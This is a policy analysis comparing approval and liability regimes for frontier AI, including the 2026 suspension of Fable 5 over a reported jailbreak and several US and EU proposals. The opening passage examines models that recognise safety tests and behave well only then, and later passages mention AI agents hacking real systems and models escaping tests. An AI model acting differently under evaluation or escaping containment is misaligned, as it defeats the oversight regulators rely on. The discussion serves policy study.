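Tests could become much less reliable if a model can recognise them. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 5% of staged situations if it believed they were real. A regulator who ran 100 of them would have only a 0.6% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model recognises 90% of the situations as tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of all the situations, and that chance rises to 61%. Running ten times as many tests would roughly restore the original assurance, but no number would help if the model recognised every one.

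Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a simulation, as they did in the 2026 break-ins. Researchers can make tests more realistic, look for warning signs inside the model or watch it during a limited release, but none of these methods is yet as well established as a 28-day rat study. The problem affects capability tests less, because a model that shows it can break into a bank's network certainly has that ability. A regulator could therefore rely more safely on a test that finds a dangerous capability than on a record of good behaviour.

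### The arguments over licences

Researchers proposed licences for frontier AI well before the current models existed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear without warning during training, that developers struggle to stop misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft, copying or publication. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register advanced models and report on them, and enforcement that might include requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one. The argument about spread is the strongest, especially for models with open weights, because no later order can undo the harm.

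In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose shifting the burden of proof to developers, so that certain AI systems would be unlawful until their developers showed that the systems were, among other things, accurate, fair and not manipulative. A person harmed by an opaque system may never learn how it reached its decision, but the developer can investigate the system before release. Wagner makes a similar argument about makers of toxic products. Malgieri and Pasquale's argument is more convincing for ordinary harms such as biased decisions, which developers know how to measure, than for catastrophes.

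In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha and colleagues doubt that government has the technical means or the staff to license AI. A licensing agency would have to define the harm that a licence should prevent, write criteria that track that harm, and employ people able to check whether models meet them. They also warn that proposals to make AI safe, fair, accurate and private all at once ignore conflicts between those aims. Their objection is strong against a general licence, but weaker against one covering one or two dangers that evaluators can already measure, such as the ability to carry out computer attacks.

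Other critics worry about competition. A recent article from AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that standards should come from practitioners and experience, and that government vetting could end up protecting established firms from competitors. Chemical law gives some support to this, since a fixed testing cost is a bigger burden for small producers. A rule covering only a few very expensive models would spare most start-ups, but it would still burden any that were close to catching up with the leading firms.

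### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government came close to vetoing a frontier model, though no law set out how a veto should work. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to show new models to the government voluntarily before release.

On Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

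The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without public comment. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

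**The government's reasons.** Officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's filters, known as a jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and the company had refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments.

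Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before launch, government testers, outside experts and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore halt nearly all new releases.

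Anthropic's own later tests supported it on the narrow point. They found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the body Kessler named as the source of the government's assessments thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order.

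The legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model. The regulation Commerce cited deals with military intelligence uses by a set of countries including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. A legal-technology company sued on 23 June.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a listed group of organisations and reserved the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards, according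 to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Customers lost a product they had just begun to use, and some of the hardest hit were defending computer systems. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Allied governments lost access too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". In the same month, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to about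 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026).

On the public evidence, the benefit of suspending Fable 5 is hard to see. If other models could do the same things, attackers lost little. The government may have known more than it disclosed, and The Next Web mentions unconfirmed reports of concern that a group linked to China might exploit the jailbreak.

### A veto without a published standard

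Carpenter and Ezell define approval as compulsory tests combined with a veto. The June order was a veto without the tests, and it came after release. Anthropic had no test it could have passed beforehand and no stated criterion for getting the model back. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce for the evidence behind the order, the conditions for lifting it, and whether it had judged other models by the same standard, with an answer due by 26 June (Members of Congress, 2026).

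Without a standard, nobody could tell a safety decision from a political one. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the June order as proof that cutting ties with the company had been right. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the administration created the worst version of a licensing system, arbitrary and applied after the fact. Saif Khan, a Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called it "almost vibes-based".

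The episode also taught developers to seek officials' favour. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that, if they did not follow the voluntary route, his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models. Drug companies have a similar reason to please the FDA, but the FDA publishes its rules.

An agreed scale of severity might have narrowed the dispute. After the order, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The government could have disagreed, but it would have had to explain why. Officials finished a framework for testing models in August and gave it only to the companies taking part, according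 to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear. But such a process can be too demanding, as it was under TSCA, where EPA spent ten years on its asbestos rule and then lost most of it in court. Commerce, by contrast, removed a model from worldwide use in an evening with no public record of evidence. A workable approval law would have to require enough evidence to justify a refusal, but no more than an agency could gather in weeks.

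The episode shows that withdrawal can work quickly when a developer runs the model on its own servers. A government that could rely on this would need less certainty before approving a release. The same letter would have had no effect if Anthropic had published the weights.

### How far do the chemical laws carry over?

**Tonnage and computing power.** REACH sets data requirements by tonnage, and AI laws can set them by the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Both measures are crude, but regulators can check them easily before anyone knows the real danger. Tonnage is a proxy for how many people a substance will reach, while computing power is a proxy for how capable a model will be. Computing power is the less stable measure because the amount needed for a given ability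 keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with ten times the threshold while staying below it in a little over two years. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, to get some of its abilities with far less computing power. Regulators would therefore have to supplement the threshold with capability tests.

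**Dossiers and safety reports.** Under REACH, companies wrote their own dossiers, and many were deficient. AI developers also write their own safety reports, and Carpenter and Ezell describe their documentation as inconsistent and incomplete. Just as chemical companies could argue from data on a similar substance, a developer can claim that tests on the last version of a model still hold for the new one. But AI safety reports are easier to check. Repeating a 90-day animal study takes months, while an agency with access to a model can rerun many evaluations in days, as CAISI's work on Fable 5's filters suggests. It could therefore check every dossier, which ECHA never could. However, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that chemical regulators don't face.

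**Old chemicals and released models.** TSCA's exemption for existing chemicals protected them from newer competitors. The June order had a similar effect for a few weeks, when Fable 5 was offline but GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws, remained available. A rule covering only new models would do the same and might push users towards older models with weaker safeguards. The problem should fade faster than it did with chemicals, because developers replace and retire the models on their own servers within a few years, whereas companies sold some solvents for generations. But copies of open-weight models can last indefinitely, and new software tools can make an old model more capable after release. A single test of old models would therefore be less conclusive than a single test of old chemicals, which do not become more toxic in storage.

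**Backlogs.** An AI regulator would receive far fewer cases than EPA does for new chemicals. Suppose that ten developers each release six significant versions a year and that each review takes eight specialists six weeks. The agency would need about 63 reviewers, each working 46 weeks a year. If fine-tuned versions also counted and 1,000 models a year needed review, it would need more than 1,000 reviewers. The size of the queue therefore depends mainly on how the law defines a new product.

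Delay would matter more for frontier models than for chemicals, because a year's wait could outlast a model's time at the frontier. The law would also have to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. TSCA let companies go ahead in that case until 2016 and has since required them to wait. Letting AI developers go ahead would reduce approval to notification whenever the agency fell behind, while making them wait would block releases whenever the agency had too few reviewers.

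## How can approval and liability be combined, and what have governments chosen?

A law that creates an approval or liability regime can also widen, limit or abolish the other. Using both can work better than using either alone, because a minimum standard covers firms that could not pay for the harm they do, while the threat of damages leads the most dangerous firms to exceed the standard. How well the combination works depends largely on what a firm owes if it meets the standard and still harms someone.

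### Four designs

The simplest design is to set a minimum standard and leave firms that meet it open to full liability. American courts take roughly this approach unless a statute requires something else. Breaking a safety rule can be enough to prove carelessness. Following the rule counts in a firm's favour, but the firm can still be found liable, so it has a reason to take precautions that the rule-writers missed.

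Under a compliance defence, meeting the standard protects the firm wholly or partly from liability. This gives firms certainty and a reason to submit to regulation, but little reason to do more than the regulator requires.

A government can also make firms prove that they could pay for harm they cause. American coal companies, for example, must post a bond before they start a surface mine and get it back only after restoring the land. The money is set aside before any harm happens, whereas Johns-Manville never had to set money aside for asbestos. A bond ties up capital, which favours rich firms, and somebody has to estimate the possible damage in advance. Compulsory insurance ties up less money but depends on insurers being willing to sell it.

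The last design caps each firm's liability and makes the whole industry pay into a fund for victims. The care model from earlier sections shows how the four designs differ. Suppose a developer with $20 billion could cause an accident that does $100 billion of harm. The ideal spending on care is $69.1 million, but the regulator underestimates the danger and requires only $40 million. Care and expected harm are in millions of dollars.

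| Design | Most that the developer can lose | Care | Expected harm | Share of losses that victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard with full liability | $20 billion | 53.0 | 50 | 20% |
| Standard with a complete compliance defence | Nothing | 40.0 | 183 | None |
| Standard, full liability and $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $40 billion, shared with the insurer | 59.9 | 25 | 40% |
| Standard, with ten developers sharing the cost equally | $10 billion | 46.1 | 100 | 100% |

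The third row assumes that the insurer supervises the developer so closely that the two act as one firm. The fourth assumes that all ten developers can pay $10 billion. The fund is the best design for victims, but it weakens the developer's incentive because competitors pay nine-tenths of the bill. If those competitors could supervise the developer perfectly, they would make it spend the ideal 69.1.

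The compliance defence does worst here only because the regulator chose the wrong standard. If the regulator had required 69.1, the defence would not have reduced care, although victims of any accident would still have gone uncompensated.

### The nuclear industry's shared fund

The best-known shared fund covers American nuclear power stations. In 1957 insurers would not sell enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most then available, and promised up to $500 million of public money on top. A 1975 amendment began to replace the public money with contributions from the industry.

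The scheme now has two layers. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, including a 5% surcharge for legal costs. With 95 reactors in the pool, the second layer comes to about $15.8 billion and the total to about $16.3 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years. Nobody is liable for damage above the total, but the act commits Congress to consider what further compensation is needed.

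After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up the defence that they were careful, which makes their liability close to strict. The insurance covers suppliers and contractors too, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. Congress has renewed the act several times, most recently until the end of 2065.

Operators have never had to contribute to the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million for the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer. The two layers together would fall far short of the cost of a disaster like the one at Fukushima in 2011. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of compensation and off-site clean-up at 13.5 trillion yen, then about $115 billion, or seven times the American limit.

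The cap gives the operator that causes an accident little financial reason to prevent it, since it contributes about 1% of the second layer. The need for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence to run a reactor makes up for this, as does the prospect of a serious accident destroying the operator's own plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what victims received. Within months of that accident, the industry also set up a body to inspect its members' plants, partly because a second accident anywhere could have closed them all.

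AI developers differ from reactor operators on both points. No law requires them to have a licence, and a model that helps criminals attack a thousand companies leaves its developer's data centres intact. There are also far fewer AI developers than reactors. Ten developers would each have to promise $10 billion to raise $100 billion, and they might have to pay just when a disaster had frightened their customers and investors. A fund would therefore pay victims more reliably than it would prevent accidents, so a strong regulator would still be needed.

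### When approval blocks lawsuits

American medicine has several compliance defences, mostly because Congress worded its laws differently. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency. Makers of generic drugs must copy the original label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court barred similar claims against them. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or a generic.

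Medical devices follow a different rule. The federal statute forbids states to impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bars most injury claims over devices that the FDA has fully approved. It had earlier allowed claims over devices that enter the market through a shorter procedure, in which the maker shows that the device resembles an existing product. According to the Court, a full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours and a short one about 20. Firms thus get protection in return for close review, and this exchange is the strongest argument for a compliance defence.

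The latest ruling extends this logic to pesticides. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. EPA had approved that label and never required such a warning. On 25 June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Supreme Court reversed the award by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* explains that federal law forbids a company to change an approved label without EPA's permission and forbids states to add their own labelling requirements, which include a jury's demand for a warning.

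Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the federal requirement is a continuing duty not to sell a mislabelled product, which a company can breach even if its label was approved. She noted that EPA had once fined Monsanto for inadequate warnings about a leak risk on a label the agency had approved, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026).

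The ruling ends the main claim in thousands of lawsuits. In its favor, regulators in several countries share EPA's view of glyphosate, Roundup's traditional active ingredient, so juries may have been punishing a company for an accurate label. But in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer. If EPA is wrong, correcting the error now depends on the company's own reports, EPA's monitoring and petitions from the public. The majority thought these were enough, but DuPont withheld information about PFAS that it had a legal duty to report, which gives reason to doubt that companies' reports can be relied on.

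Hjelmaas expects other industries with similar approval systems and similarly worded statutes to cite the decision, and the law firm Dechert lists over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. TSCA, by contrast, preserves injury claims. Since 2016 it has limited what states may regulate once EPA has acted on a chemical, but it provides that EPA's findings do not decide a lawsuit for either side. A worker who falls ill can still sue a company whose solvent has passed an EPA review.

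There is little evidence on how these defences affect safety. The study of vaccine makers found no loss of safety when their liability fell, but vaccines go through unusually thorough trials, and a tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund. From 1996 to 2024 Michigan shielded the makers of most FDA-approved drugs from liability, which kept its residents out of the litigation over Vioxx. This shows who bore the cost, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because a company selling the same pill in fifty states would be unlikely to change it for one.

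### Europe: a duty to report, and strict liability for defects

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models much as REACH treats chemicals. Since August 2025 developers have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. A developer whose model passes the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

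A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains what this means for safety. Developers that sign it send the Commission a report on each new model by the time they release it, but need not wait for a reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has therefore chosen registration with a power to withdraw models. Its regulator can also impose fines, which ECHA cannot do, since only national governments can fine a firm for a poor chemical dossier.

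Liability comes from a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data files. Victims of slow-developing injuries have up to 25 years to claim instead of 10. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose network an AI agent has broken into must rely on other laws.

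The directive also combines the two regimes. A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury if the victim shows that the presumed fact is likely. These rules address the difficulty of proving harm that defeated many victims of toxic chemicals.

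Complying with regulation gives a manufacturer little protection from liability. A manufacturer avoids liability if obeying the law caused the defect, but this will seldom be true of an AI model. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This defence depends on what science could reveal, so a developer gains nothing by choosing not to look for defects. But it may succeed for the harms that worry experts most, because many of them still have no reliable test.

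The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had influenced the AI's output. Industry objected to overlapping rules, member states disagreed, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Negligence claims over AI, including most claims by businesses, remain subject to 27 sets of national rules.

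### California and New York: disclosure without a veto

California first tried a stronger mixture with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue those that did not. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

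These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state has no power to block a release.

New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though no agency would have applied this legal standard before release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace much of the text with rules closer to California's. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates a supervisory office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois lawmakers passed a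 third frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

These laws leave ordinary injury claims in place and may make them easier. If a developer publishes a promise to run a test and then skips it, a plaintiff can quote the promise in court, which gives developers some reason to promise little. Polinsky and Shavell's work on compulsory disclosure raises a similar worry that firms required to disclose test results may run fewer tests.

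### The federal government: voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the federal government examine new models early if developers agree, but gives it no right to refuse them. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' ability to attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

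Those 30 days come before release to selected partners, which may happen well before sale to the public. The order sets no consequence for a bad result. Under section 3(c), it cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks that voluntary arrangements tend to become a standard of care when most of an industry joins them. Courts often judge care by industry practice, so a developer that skipped the review might look negligent after an accident, even though the order created no duty. But because the tests are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model is covered, and a jury could hardly compare its conduct with a standard that nobody is allowed to describe in public.

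Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the disclaimer did not stop the government from acting as though it had a veto. Officials have since relied on promises and existing law. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that described "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On 9 October, a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify the penalty for failing to do so.

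*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law will work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage, or how careful its developer must be. The developer and the customer who gave the agent its instructions can each blame the other. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He thought state injury law and the federal ban on unfair business practices could adapt to AI, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test that legislators wrote for people.

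### Bills to block models

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting the most direct American proposal for a veto. The majority leader, John Thune, led the talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty to design the most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, a federal power to block unsafe releases, and a right for companies to challenge the decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

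That last provision would move some of the burden of proof to the developer, as REACH does for data. The negotiators published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests. Without compulsory tests, a blocking power would have the same weakness as the June suspension. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

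The tests come from an older bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and it would bar developers who don't take part from releasing their systems. Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at the September hearing.

### Bills to widen liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over a model's design or warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists two further grounds, which are breaking an express promise and deploying a product with an unreasonably dangerous defect.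 The reasonable-care ground is ordinary negligence, and it has the drawback Weil identifies, that a court may accept the industry's usual methods as sufficient care.

The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before deploying their systems there. This would make it easier for victims to sue, but collecting money from a company with no American assets would be as hard as before. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would cover any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. This would help past victims, though it could not change how developers had already behaved.

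Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced one of two newer proposals that respond to AI agents hacking real systems. Their bill would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for such incidents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley described it as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, so it is harder to prove than negligence. The configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents looks more like carelessness, so a developer might not be liable under the bill for the kind of accident that inspired it. The criminal penalties could still matter to executives, who, like the managers at DuPont, may otherwise risk little personally.

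Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's AI agents cause harm (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In March 2026 a Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, had proposed that both developers and deployers have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

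### Bills that trade audits for preemption

The most detailed federal design began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. In exchange, federal law would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

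In July the same sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), all developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report with each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.

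A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

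A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new findings. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. No other federal power could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. These rules would address most of the complaints about the June suspension. Like REACH, they would require the firm to produce the evidence and the government to make the case for a ban.

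The weak point is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. This gives the verifier a reason to be lenient, because the developer could switch to a more lenient rival. The bill addresses this with licences, a ban on misleading reports and an annual GAO study of the verifiers' independence. It also sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the audit and verification rules and $10 million a day for defying a suspension.

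The preemption clause would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and so override much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would not affect generally applicable laws, which normally include injury law. A developer that passed every audit could still face a negligence claim, unlike a pesticide maker after *Durnell*.

| Proposal | Main design | Position |
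|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Duty of care and a power to block releases | No text published, talks stalled in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, emergency suspensions and limits on state law | Introduced July 2026, in House committee |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal product liability for AI | Introduced September 2025, not enacted |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026, not enacted |
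| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Draft released October 2026 |

Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. According to Aidala, Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so they will control the next Congress. At the September hearing, Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards, while most Republicans other than Hawley stressed competition with China. Trump could still veto what Congress passes.

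### Certificates or strict liability

Two proposals from outside government take opposite views on how to treat a developer that has met a standard. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes that a government body license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. Certification would protect a developer from injury claims over its customers' misuse of its models. If a certifier ignored violations, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

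Ball's case rests partly on the concern that juries would otherwise set safety standards, one accident at a time, for a technology they do not understand, and that developers could not know those standards beforehand. Ball also argues that private bodies could hire experts and revise their standards faster than an agency. Theoretical work by Henry and colleagues offers some support, since it favours approval over liability for products with large spillovers.

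The protection would cover only misuse by others. A developer whose model escaped from a test, as several did in 2026, would remain liable. But victims of misuse already have the weakest claims, and a certified developer would have no financial reason to go beyond the certificate. Certifiers would also compete for paying customers. Losing a licence is a strong threat only if the government notices the failure in time. Revoking one would also punish every developer the certifier had approved, including careful ones, so officials might be reluctant to do it.

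The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, supports the opposite approach in a model bill based on strict liability. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposes a version of the idea in which developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. Developers of less dangerous systems would face the ordinary fault-based rules.

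This avoids having to decide which safety methods are good enough, a question neither courts nor certifiers can yet answer well. It gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers, and to build a narrower or less autonomous system when one would be enough. Joint liability also keeps victims out of the dispute between developer and customer that Eastland describes.

Strict liability would still have the limits described earlier for catastrophes and for products with large spillovers. Making each company liable for the whole loss also risks repeating the asbestos litigation, in which plaintiffs turned to solvent firms with weak connections to the harm. A small company that adapted someone else's model could be sued in the same way.

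If criminals used a certified model to do $100 billion of damage, the developer in the earlier table would pay nothing under Ball's scheme and its whole $20 billion under strict liability. Either way, at least $80 billion of the damage would go uncompensated. A legislature could narrow the gap by requiring developers to pay for certification, for example through compulsory insurance or contributions to a shared fund, and using the money to compensate victims who can't claim against a certified developer.
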